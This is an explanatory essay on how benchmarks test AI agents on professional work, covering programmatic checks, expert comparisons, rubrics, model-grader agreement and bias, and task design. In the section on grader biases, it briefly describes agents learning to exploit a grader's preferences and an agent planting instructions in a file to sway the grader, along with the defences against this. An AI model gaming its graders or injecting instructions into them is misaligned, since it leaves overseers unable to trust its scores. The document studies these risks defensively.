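More than 250 specialists contributed to the benchmark, which had 1,490 tasks at launch in June 2026. They submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The benchmark covers 55 fields, from accounting and radiology to animation and manufacturing, but excludes physical work. The agent gets up to five hours and a computer with the relevant professional software.

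Sun and colleagues accept a task only if it produces a measurable result. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", since nobody can say in advance what the right game looks like. A request to reproduce an existing game would be acceptable, because a program can play both versions and compare the maps and characters. If an expert proposes having an AI model judge whether the work looks right, the team redesigns the task or drops it.

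One manufacturing task shows how such a check works. The agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts a part out of a block. A program simulates the cutting and gives a score of zero if the tool hits something it shouldn't. Otherwise, it samples 10,000 points on the surface of the finished part and compares them with the correct shape. If *a* is the share of points within 0.3 mm of that shape and *b* is the share within 2 mm, then

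score = 0.70*a* + 0.30*b*.

A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and all of them within 2 mm would score 0.86.

Programs can check at least some expert work. Code alone grades 93.2% of the kinds of task in the public collection. For the rest, such as rendered scenes and short videos, an AI model mostly answers narrow questions about visible details. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two other broad tests of professional work, depend on human graders instead.

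Sun and colleagues chose tasks that programs could check, so their 93.2% does not measure the share of all professional work that programs could check. Only two of the 122 tasks in the November version involve legal work. One requires the agent to calculate fees from a billing register, which is real legal work but leaves out most of what clients want from a lawyer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that existing tests almost never examine whether the profession would accept the result.

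Checking answers with a program also makes it hard to test whether an agent notices that a rule applies, because a program usually needs the answer in a fixed form. In a task on simulating plastic moulding, for example, the agent receives a template that lists every figure it has to report. If Anna's tax advice had to include a box labelled "last date on which a sale qualifies", a program could easily check the date, but the label would tell the agent about the deadline. A person or a model can grade free-form advice without giving the agent that hint.

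### How scores on *Agents' Last Exam* have risen

At launch, the best agent, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. On the hardest of three task groups, the average pass rate across agents was below 1%, and no agent completed more than one of the 38 tasks. Scores have since risen quickly.

| Date | Public tasks | Agent | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
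| June 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% |
| July 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.6% |
| Autumn 2026 | 147 | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% |
| November 2026 (v1.1) | 122 | Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | 45.9% |

The July figure comes from Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter by the group that leads the benchmark. The autumn figure comes from Snorkel AI's archived results page, *Agents' Last Exam*. Both are pass rates, whereas the 59.3% in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra is the average score, which includes partial credit. The model's pass rate on the autumn tasks was 34.2%.

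Part of the latest rise in scores comes from the change in tasks. Opus 5.5 went from 38.2% on the autumn tasks to 43.4% on v1.1, and GPT-6 Astra went from 34.2% to 42.6%. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 30% on both the July tasks and v1.1, so the new set isn't easier for every model. The increase from June to autumn is better evidence of progress because the number of tasks was nearly the same.

Sun and colleagues think lack of domain knowledge is the main obstacle. They classified the failures of Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. Agents that didn't know the specialist software often wrote an improvised program instead of using it.

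However, an agent can misunderstand a task without lacking specialised knowledge, and some of the published examples point to other causes, such as carelessness. In the plastic-moulding task, the agent set up the simulation in the right software but estimated some of the figures instead of taking them from the results. In another task, it had to compare two radiologists' markings on each of nine chest X-rays, but it examined only a few closely and used rules of thumb for the others.

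Results also vary widely by field. Across several harnesses, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, about 50% to 55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suspect that developers train models on far more code-related tasks than on other specialist work.

### Programming in specialised fields

Comparing programming tasks across fields is more controlled, since the agent writes code in every field and only the subject changes. *IndustryCode* (2026) compared models' success on programming problems from 15 industrial areas. On the smaller problems, models averaged 62.35% in finance and business and 59.18% in information technology, but 33.50% in semiconductors and microelectronics. On complete problems, which combine several smaller ones, they averaged 42.08% in information technology and 21.88%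 in semiconductors.

The researchers blame the low semiconductor scores on missing industrial knowledge and on specialised programming languages. These are separate problems, because an engineer may understand a circuit and still not know the language used to describe it. The semiconductor problems may also be harder in other ways, so the gap of almost 29 points isn't a direct measure of missing knowledge.

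*DSL-Bench* (2026), which covers programming languages made for one purpose, cites several benchmarks as evidence that code generation ability is "domain-conditioned", meaning that a model's success in one field of programming doesn't guarantee success in another.

Supplying more domain material doesn't always help, because a model can have a rule available and still be unable to use it. *KOCO-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can learn a field's programming knowledge from a collection of code and documentation. Two of its experiments gave models relevant passages to read or trained them on examples made from the collection. Either way, the models solved fewer than 10% of tasks on the first attempt, averaged across fields.

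Some coding benchmarks also match results in a specialised field better than others. The table shows OpenAI's figures for two coding benchmarks and for Terminal-Bench Science, whose tasks come from researchers' scientific work.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
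| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% | 21.4% |

DeepSWE would have been a poor guide to the scientific results. Astra and Opus 5 are less than half a point apart on DeepSWE but almost 35 points apart on the scientific tasks, and Fable 5.1 ranks last on DeepSWE but second in science. Terminal-Bench 4.0 ranks the models in the same order as the scientific benchmark, except that the bottom two are swapped. This supports the view that coding ability and specialist ability rise together, although the comparison covers only five models and both Terminal-Bench tests involve working at a command line.

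The kind of task can affect results even when the subject stays the same. The position paper *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models on editing, generating and completing code for Django, a web framework that also features heavily in SWE-bench. It found that SWE-bench rankings may not reliably predict which model does best at these other tasks. Some differences between fields may therefore reflect the format of the work rather than specialised knowledge.

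### How much models already know

There is strong evidence that leading models have already learned most of what is in textbooks, which a defender of general benchmarks could cite in reply. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI has closed *TaxEval*, a test of tax questions, to new models because it no longer separates the best ones. The top score was 80.38%.

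Models can also use much of this knowledge. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor hired 12 licensed junior accountants to do four accounting tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. About 18 months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

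These results are mainly evidence that models know the rules. Mercor simplified the tasks from a harder benchmark and defined them clearly, so the accountants and the model had less need to work out what mattered. A tax question also makes the subject clear, whereas in DAYJOB: Tax the agent may have to notice a line in a dispatch log. The assignments there are also long and strictly graded, so the low pass rates don't prove that noticing is the main difficulty. But Astra's advice to Anna shows that a model can apply a rule correctly and still miss one of its consequences. Opus found the deadline every time, so current models can make this kind of connection, and more training may well make them better at it.

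Textbook knowledge helps least with an organisation's unwritten practices, such as the student nurses' exemption from deposits. A model could know every housing law in the country and still ask the nurses for a deposit, unless someone at the agency had written the exemption down or the model asked about it. Mercor (2026) similarly wrote missing information into the task files when it revised one of its benchmarks in September. Scores rose overall, though Mercor also repaired some of the agents' tools, which may account for part of the rise. It considers the new version fairer.

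## Grading work that has no single right answer

Even when the files contain every fact an agent needs, good work can take many forms. Two housing lawyers could draft different tenancy agreements from the same notes, and a landlord could safely sign either. No hidden test can cover every acceptable version, so someone has to judge the finished work.

Benchmark designers have three main ways to grade work that has no single right answer. They can show experts two pieces of work, hide who produced each, and ask which is better. They can have experts write a rubric in advance and check the work against it. Or they can give either job to a model grader, an AI model that judges another model's work.

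### Blind comparison by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used blind comparison to test models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task would take an expert about seven hours.

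OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and had experts grade models' work on them. A grader from the relevant occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the work and explains the ranking. The model's work counts as a win, a tie or a loss against the professional's. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's score averages 1,980 comparisons.

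The best model in the October 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Among OpenAI's models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do much better.

Comparisons took over an hour each. An expert's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86, based on median wages. At an hour each, 1,980 comparisons would take about 250 working days, although the time per comparison falls when an expert ranks several models' work in one sitting.

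People who use agents at work face a similar cost. Suppose an expert tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert would need without the model, and *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough, the average time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

For GPT-5, *M* is about 4.5 minutes, *R* is 109 minutes and *H* is 404 minutes. With a win rate *w* of 0.39, the total is about 360 minutes. The expert saves only about 44 minutes, even though GPT-5 works 90 times as fast.

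The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some graders may have guessed which model they were reading. A win rate also doesn't show what the experts valued. Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

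A loss also doesn't mean that the work was useless. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of cases, including about 3% rated catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. In the remaining cases, roughly half, they judged the work usable but worse than the professional's. Usable and catastrophic losses lower the win rate equally, although an employer would care a great deal about the difference.

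### Why experts' disagreements limit a score

In GDPval, agreement between two experts who graded the same work averaged 71%, including partial credit. Each grade was a loss (0), a tie (0.5) or a win (1), and agreement was 1 minus the difference between the two grades, so a win and a tie counted as half an agreement. Two people choosing among the three grades at random would score 56%.

A simplified case shows what this level of agreement does to a score. Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work really is better, and each expert independently recognises it with probability *q*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

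*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

For this to equal 71%, *q* must be about 0.82, so even a perfect grader would agree with any one expert only about 82% of the time.

The experts' mistakes also pull win rates towards 50%. A model whose work was truly better on 80% of tasks would win only about 69% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18). More comparisons would narrow the margin of error around 69% but wouldn't bring the figure closer to 80%.

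If the experts want different things, neither piece of work is better, and the win rate reflects the graders' tastes. An agreement figure can't separate mistakes from differences in taste.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied why experts disagree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the causes of disagreement that came up.

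| Cause of disagreement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty matter | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the original question | 5% |
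| Other | 19% |

When two researchers disagree, discussion can correct a misreading or bring up earlier work. It is less likely to settle whether novelty matters more than feasibility, and no fact would prove either of them wrong about that.

Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. For every other combination of confidence and stage, it stayed between 42% and 59%. The finished benchmark uses only these judgements, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. A more conventional estimate is 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

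Selecting pairs this way makes the labels more reliable by removing close calls. Among proposals that answered the same question, only 18 of 58 pairs met the two-point rule. A high score on TASTE would therefore show that a model can recognise clear differences in quality, but not that it can judge the close calls.

Labeling took researchers about 90 hours in total, or ten minutes per proposal for each scorer. A commenter discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that ten minutes was long enough to form a considered opinion.

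### Expert-written rubrics

With a rubric, experts do most of their work before any agent starts. For *sudo L7*, the person who creates each task also writes the criteria, notes on how to apply them, and background facts about the software. The grader marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail and gives reasons. It isn't told which criteria are gating, so Surge AI can change the pass rule later and recalculate every score without grading the work again.

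Writing a rubric probably takes many hours, since maintainers spent 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, but the designer can reuse it for any number of attempts. A blind comparison needs more expert time for every new model.

A rubric becomes unreliable when an agent does something the rubric's author didn't expect. In Surge AI's example of the server that loses failed messages, a narrow criterion might require the agent to save each message in a database. An agent that put failed messages in a queue and retried them would then fail, even though the server would no longer lose messages. Surge AI avoids this by telling the grader to "Judge the outcome, not the route." It also runs several agents on each task to check that the rubric covers the range of their responses.

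A forgotten criterion is harder to notice. If no criterion mentions customers' privacy, an agent can expose their names and still pass.

### How often model graders agree with engineers

Surge AI tested three models as graders by comparing their verdicts with a software engineer's. A second engineer graded the same work without seeing the first engineer's labels. The participants also said which of two attempts at the same task they preferred.

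| Compared with the first engineer | Same verdict on a criterion (293 verdicts) | Same preferred attempt (15 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second engineer | 85% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 9 |

The models matched the second engineer on individual criteria, but the results come from only five tasks. Whenever all three models agreed, both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own, which may have increased the engineers' agreement with the models and with each other. The table does not include GPT-6 Sol, the grader that produces the benchmark's published scores. Surge AI chose it after finding in an internal comparison that it was as good as leading models at a much lower price.

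An agreement rate of 85% may also be less impressive than it sounds, because two graders who pass most criteria will often agree by chance. If each passed 80% of the criteria at random, they would still agree on about 68% of them.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Grader A passes** | 145 | 15 |
| **Grader A fails** | 15 | 25 |

If the graders passed the same numbers of criteria but chose them at random, both would pass a criterion 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of chance-corrected agreement, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the graders cover:

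kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A grader that passed everything would agree with grader A on 80% of criteria but have a kappa of 0. If each grader passed only half the criteria, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

In the table of 200 criteria, grader B agrees with about 91% of grader A's passes but only 62.5% of A's fails, which are the verdicts that reveal an agent's mistakes. Surge AI doesn't report what share of criteria the graders passed, so the real kappa could be higher or lower than 0.53. A benchmark report should include that share or report agreement on passes and fails separately.

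### How grading errors add up

A strict pass rule magnifies these errors. *sudo L7* has about six gating criteria per task, and one miss fails the attempt. Suppose an agent does flawless work and the grader judges each of six gating criteria correctly 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, the attempt's chance of passing is

0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38.

The grader would wrongly fail the other 62% of such attempts, but it would wrongly pass only about 7% of attempts that missed exactly one criterion (0.15 × 0.85⁵).

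The assumptions behind the 38% are probably too pessimistic. One is that every disagreement with the engineer is the model grader's mistake. Another is that errors are equally common on criteria the agent has met and on those it has missed. If we instead use the 91% agreement on passes from the table of 200 criteria, a flawless attempt would pass about 55% of the time. Errors may also cluster, because a grader that misunderstands one part of the code may get several criteria wrong on one attempt and judge everything correctly on others. If errors always came together, a flawless attempt would pass 85% of the time.

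Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, which also suggests that the true figure is higher than 38%, since an agent would be unlikely to pass half its attempts if flawless work usually failed.

Three independent graders deciding by majority vote would judge 94% of criteria correctly and pass a flawless attempt about 69% of the time. Running one model three times would help less, because it might repeat the same mistake. Surge AI currently grades each attempt once.

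If the grader makes similar errors on every model's work, the ranking of the models can still be about right. The larger problem is treating a pass rate as the share of work an engineer would accept.

### Model graders on overall quality

Without a rubric, model graders have done worse. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to compare work the way their experts did. It agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, five percentage points below the agreement between two experts. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because they needed internet access or software it couldn't run.

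Both kinds of agreement were highest when the work came from weak models, because a grader can easily tell poor work from a professional's. A grader that performs well on older agents may therefore be less reliable on newer, stronger ones.

On TASTE, models had to predict which of two research proposals human researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the worst was right 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so most models' results were indistinguishable from guessing.

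A low score on TASTE doesn't prove that a model has poor judgement, because the labels record the opinions of a small group and the models couldn't search the web or discuss the proposals as the researchers had.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) grades work by experimental results instead of opinion. A model designs experiments for one of eight research problems, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Sherburn compares how much computing the model and a human expert need to reach the same score. The expert result for each problem is the best of the attempts made by two or more people. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

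The two findings don't conflict, because choosing between written proposals and running experiments are different skills, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Baig and colleagues tested. But a measured outcome, where one is available, is better evidence than a grader's opinion. Most professional work can't be tested this way within a few days; a contract's faults, for example, may show only when the parties have a dispute.

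### Biases in model graders

More grading reduces random errors but not bias, which pushes every verdict in the same direction. Baig and colleagues found that changing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Designers can show each pair in both orders and average the results, as Baig and colleagues did. Even so, the models most sensitive to order tended to score lowest.

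The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions included the human graders' rubric, which said not to focus on this. When two proposals answered the same question, the models based 42% of their explanations on it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although only 18 pairs were available for this test.

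Example judgements didn't reliably help. Going by their explanations, models given examples often seemed to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked and choose on that basis.

A model may also favour its own work. The GPT-5 grader in GDPval agreed less with human experts about work from OpenAI's stronger models. Surge AI's grader is also an OpenAI model, but Anthropic's models hold the top three places on its leaderboard, so any favouritism towards OpenAI didn't decide those places. It could still affect lower places, such as GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.7-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1.

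Agents may learn to exploit a grader's preferences. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is already good at this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he warns that the work an AI grader scores highly might not be what the user wanted.

An agent could also try to influence the grader, for example by leaving instructions for it in a file. Surge AI's grader ignores instruction files in the workspace, and the software marks off test output so that the grader doesn't treat it as part of its own instructions. An agent can't exploit a grader's taste when a program does the checking, as in Laban and colleagues' measurements of document damage, but it can still exploit gaps in the program.

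### What a list of criteria leaves out

Concrete criteria are usually easier to grade because the grader knows what evidence to look for. Anyone can check whether a wedding speech mentions both grandmothers. To decide whether the speech is warm, a grader has to choose what counts as warmth. To decide whether it is good, the grader also has to weigh warmth against humour and length, and different graders will weigh them differently.

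A benchmark designer can also ask about one aspect of quality at a time. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals based on papers submitted to a conference. Its labels come only from reviewers' soundness scores, so a model doesn't have to guess how much a reviewer valued novelty.

Surge AI's results fit this explanation only partly. GPT-6 Astra matched the engineer on 86% of criteria but on only nine of 15 overall preferences. The two engineers agreed with each other on 85% of criteria and 14 of the 15 preferences. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that overall preferences were easier for people, but an expert may well see immediately that one attempt is better and still be unsure about a particular criterion.

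Rubrics also move some of the disagreement to an earlier stage, when their writers decide what to include and which failures should be decisive. Two graders could agree on every criterion even if another expert would have written a very different list. Surge AI's study measures how consistently graders apply a rubric, not whether engineers would agree on what belongs in it.

Some qualities are also hard to break into separate criteria. A speech could mention both grandmothers, last four minutes and avoid every embarrassing story, yet still sound like a list of facts. Adding a criterion that the speech should flow well brings back the broad judgement the rubric was meant to avoid.

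Designers can look for such gaps by having experts compare a sample of the same work blind. If the experts keep preferring attempts that score badly on the rubric, their written reasons may show what the rubric omits.

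## Building tasks that represent professional work

Careful grading can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. Even if a benchmark graded every bug fix perfectly, a law firm would learn little from it about how well an agent drafts contracts. Designers have to decide which work to sample, then turn it into tasks that help them explain why an agent failed.

### Which work benchmarks sample

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and had a language model match each one to O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. The model's matches agreed with those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

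O\*NET's entries form a tree. One path runs from business and financial operations to accountants, and from there to preparing journal entries. The researchers calculate how much of the tree a set of tasks covers:

coverage = number of different paths that the tasks match / number of paths in the tree.

SWE-bench covers three of the 23 broad fields in O\*NET's tree of occupations (13.0%). GDPval covers 11 (47.8%) with only 220 tasks, and all the benchmarks together cover 13 (56.5%). Coverage is a generous measure, because a single task is enough to cover a path through the tree.

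The number of tasks in each field is more uneven. Computing and mathematics makes up 7.6% of US employment. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, the field has 8,622 benchmark tasks, about 45% of the 19,179 that Wang and colleagues count across all fields. (A task can count in more than one field.) Management, where 88% of the work is digital, has 1.4% of the tasks, and law, where 70% is digital, has 0.3%. Some common activities, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, have none.

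The Decoder's headline claim that benchmarks ignore 92% of the labour market is exaggerated, since more than half of the examples fall outside computing.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. That fits SWE-bench, which uses bug reports that already have fixes and tests. But the researchers infer this motive from the pattern of tasks and don't report asking any designers. They also point out that software can speed up work in many other fields, which would be a better reason to build coding tasks.

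Counting tasks doesn't show how well models perform on them. A shortage of legal tasks only means that there is less evidence either way.

Most jobs involve many activities, so adding a few tasks for each occupation wouldn't solve the problem. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), for example, covers only two of the ten work activities relevant to economists. Benchmark designers also disagree about which work matters most. GDPval focuses on economically valuable tasks, while *JobBench* (2026) focuses on work that experts most want to delegate. A company choosing an agent for itself can take the simpler approach of sampling the work its staff did last month.

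### Describing what a task represents

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, explain how to report what a task represents. Their method has three main steps:

1. **Name the work activity.** "Accounting" is too broad, because accountants analyse, inspect and keep records. "Searching" is too narrow, because people search as part of many activities. The researchers offer a list of 18 activities, which they derived from O\*NET.
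2. **Specify the tested setting.** This includes the agent's materials, tools and role, and the points in the workflow where the task starts and ends.
3. **Score the work product.** The designer lists what the next person in the workflow needs from the finished work, and then lists what the score actually checks.

The two lists in the third step often differ. Hua and colleagues call it an evaluation gap when the score doesn't cover something required by the task's instructions or the benchmark's claims. The designer should then add the check or make a narrower claim. If only the wider job requires the missing item, the score is still valid for what the benchmark claims to test.

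They apply this method to APEX-SWE, which Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) present as a test of economically valuable software engineering. Half of its 200 scored tasks require an agent to connect several business systems. In one public task of this kind, the agent must write a script that uploads a list of users, `users.csv`, to a dated folder in a storage service.

The task's activities are carrying out a procedure and keeping records. The setting includes the list, login details and a simulated storage service, and the task ends before anyone deploys the script. The required product is a working script and a stored file with the same rows as `users.csv`. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file's rows with those in `users.csv`.

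Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. A pass therefore shows at most that the agent's script ran and left a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, not that the right user records arrived. When the researchers added one check that compared the rows, all three faulty scripts failed and the correct one still passed.

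The researchers then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this kind and found that the tests for 13 would accept some incorrect content. Most of those 13 tasks produce many records instead of a single value. This doesn't mean agents made such errors, and APEX-SWE's published scores come from private tasks that may have better tests. Some of the benchmark's tests do check content. Kottamasu and colleagues describe an agent that failed because it reported three low-stock products instead of six.

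### One memo in eight versions

Even a well-described task doesn't show why an agent failed it. To find out, a designer can change one feature of the task at a time while keeping the right answer the same. The following invented example separately varies ambiguity, contradictions between documents and the need for specialist knowledge.

A furniture shop has 400 unsold garden chairs, and its owner wants a one-page memo on what they are worth for the year-end accounts. The agent receives 12 documents: a stock count from 31 December, a stock spreadsheet, a delivery note, two supplier invoices, the supplier's new price list, a plan for a clearance sale, a courier's rates, an insurance policy, a staff handbook and two unrelated letters.

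The chairs cost 50 each, and replacing them would cost 55 each. In the clearance sale, each will sell for 45, less 5 for delivery, which leaves 40. Under a standard accounting rule, unsold stock is valued at its cost or at what it will bring in after selling costs, whichever is lower. The 400 chairs should therefore be valued at 400 × 40 = 16,000.

Three features vary:

- **The request.** The complete request says that the memo is for the year-end accounts. The ambiguous one asks only what the chairs are worth, which could also mean the cost of replacing them for insurance purposes. A simulated client will explain the purpose if the agent asks.
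- **The sources.** In the simpler versions, only the stock count gives the number of chairs in stock. In the others, the spreadsheet says there are 460. The delivery note explains the difference: 60 chairs left on 30 December, and nobody updated the spreadsheet.
- **The rule.** The handbook either states the valuation rule or leaves it out, in which case the agent has to know it.

Every version has 12 documents, so the amount of reading hardly changes. The handbook also has to explain how to value stock for insurance. If it covered only the year-end accounts, it would give away the purpose of the ambiguous request.

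The instructions that Pu and colleagues used to create ambiguous tasks help with details like this. The instructions are to remove every mention of the missing fact while keeping the request natural, and to record the questions a good agent would ask and what would go wrong if it guessed.

The pass rates in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Version | Request | Number of chairs | Valuation rule | Pass rate |
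| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Complete | One source | Supplied | 90% |
| 2 | Ambiguous | One source | Supplied | 60% |
| 3 | Complete | Contradictory sources | Supplied | 80% |
| 4 | Complete | One source | Withheld | 80% |
| 5 | Ambiguous | Contradictory sources | Supplied | 50% |
| 6 | Ambiguous | One source | Withheld | 30% |
| 7 | Complete | Contradictory sources | Withheld | 70% |
| 8 | Ambiguous | Contradictory sources | Withheld | 20% |

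Version 8 is probably the most like real work, but a developer couldn't tell from its 20% pass rate what to fix. Versions 1 and 2 differ only in the request, so apart from chance, the 30-point drop between them must come from ambiguity. Versions 3 and 5, 4 and 6, and 7 and 8 also differ only in the request. Across all four pairs, ambiguity lowers the pass rate by an average of 40 points. Comparing pairs in the same way shows that contradictory sources lower it by 10 points and withholding the rule lowers it by 20.

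The averages don't show that ambiguity lowers performance by 30 points when the handbook states the rule but by 50 when it doesn't. A designer who ran only versions 1 to 4 would miss this difference. One possible reason for it is that an agent reading the handbook learns that a valuation depends on its purpose, and so asks what the memo is for.

The agent's wrong answers also provide clues, because each combination of mistakes in this example leads to a different figure.

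| Value used for each chair | 400 chairs | 460 chairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40, following the accounting rule | 16,000 (correct) | 18,400 |
| 50, the original cost | 20,000 | 23,000 |
| 55, the replacement cost | 22,000 | 25,300 |

An agent that answers 23,000 probably relied on the spreadsheet and missed the rule. Asking about the rule separately would help show whether the agent could recall it.

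An agent can also get the right figure by luck. If it opened only the stock count, it would use 400 chairs without noticing the contradiction. To detect this, the designer can check which files the agent opened, and can create a larger set of memo tasks in which the spreadsheet is the correct source half the time. A program can check the figure, but judging whether the memo is clear and useful takes a rubric or a blind comparison.

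### Existing benchmarks with matched versions

AM-Bench comes closest to this design, with seven versions of each task. When Huang and colleagues left the restrictions on agents' actions out of the instructions, agents still completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions. But every completed attempt broke one of the omitted restrictions, so the success rate was zero. A version that every agent fails can't show which agent is better, so designers should withhold only information that a good agent could know, find or ask for.

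Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, ran four models on three versions of 18 customer-service tasks. In the first version, the agent had all the tools it needed. In the second, it worked through a single assistant, and in the third, it had to work out which of six simulated colleagues could help. No pair of models differed clearly in the first two versions, but five of the six pairs did in the third. Because the third version had more colleagues, who never announced what they could do or referred the agent to anyone else, the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered. The eight-memo design avoids this problem by varying each feature separately.

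*Ambig-DS* (2026), which tests agents on ambiguous data-science tasks, recommends pairing complete tasks with ambiguous ones, but cautions that the results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary work. Similarly, the chair memo can measure how much an ambiguous request hurts an agent's performance, but not how often shop owners make such requests.

### Writing and checking the tasks

Someone who does the work should write the original task. Software engineers with at least three years' experience wrote APEX-SWE's integration tasks, which then went through three checks. The request had to match the documents, the tests had to accurately measure whether the request was met, and a human-written solution had to pass every test. For the chair memo, a second accountant should also attempt the hardest version without seeing the answer. If the accountant can't reach 16,000, the missing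 information may be impossible to recover.

An AI model can help draft the other versions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for AM-Bench, but people need to review them. After their first batch of runs, Hsu and Lu found that eight of their 18 task descriptions misrepresented the customer's side of the original task. They corrected the descriptions and repeated 384 attempts.

Simulated clients need the same scrutiny. Designers use them because recruiting real users for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, 2026). But simulated clients are often too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 AI models in the same role. The models were more cooperative than the people and tended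 to give all their information at the start, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

In one conversation quoted in *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it. If the shop owner likewise mentioned the accounts in the first message, the request would no longer be ambiguous. Hsu and Lu avoid this by releasing each of the customer's facts only when the agent asks for it.

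Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing the model that simulates the client changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Designers should therefore test every agent with the same simulated client and repeat some of the tasks with real people in that role.

### Keeping answers out of training data

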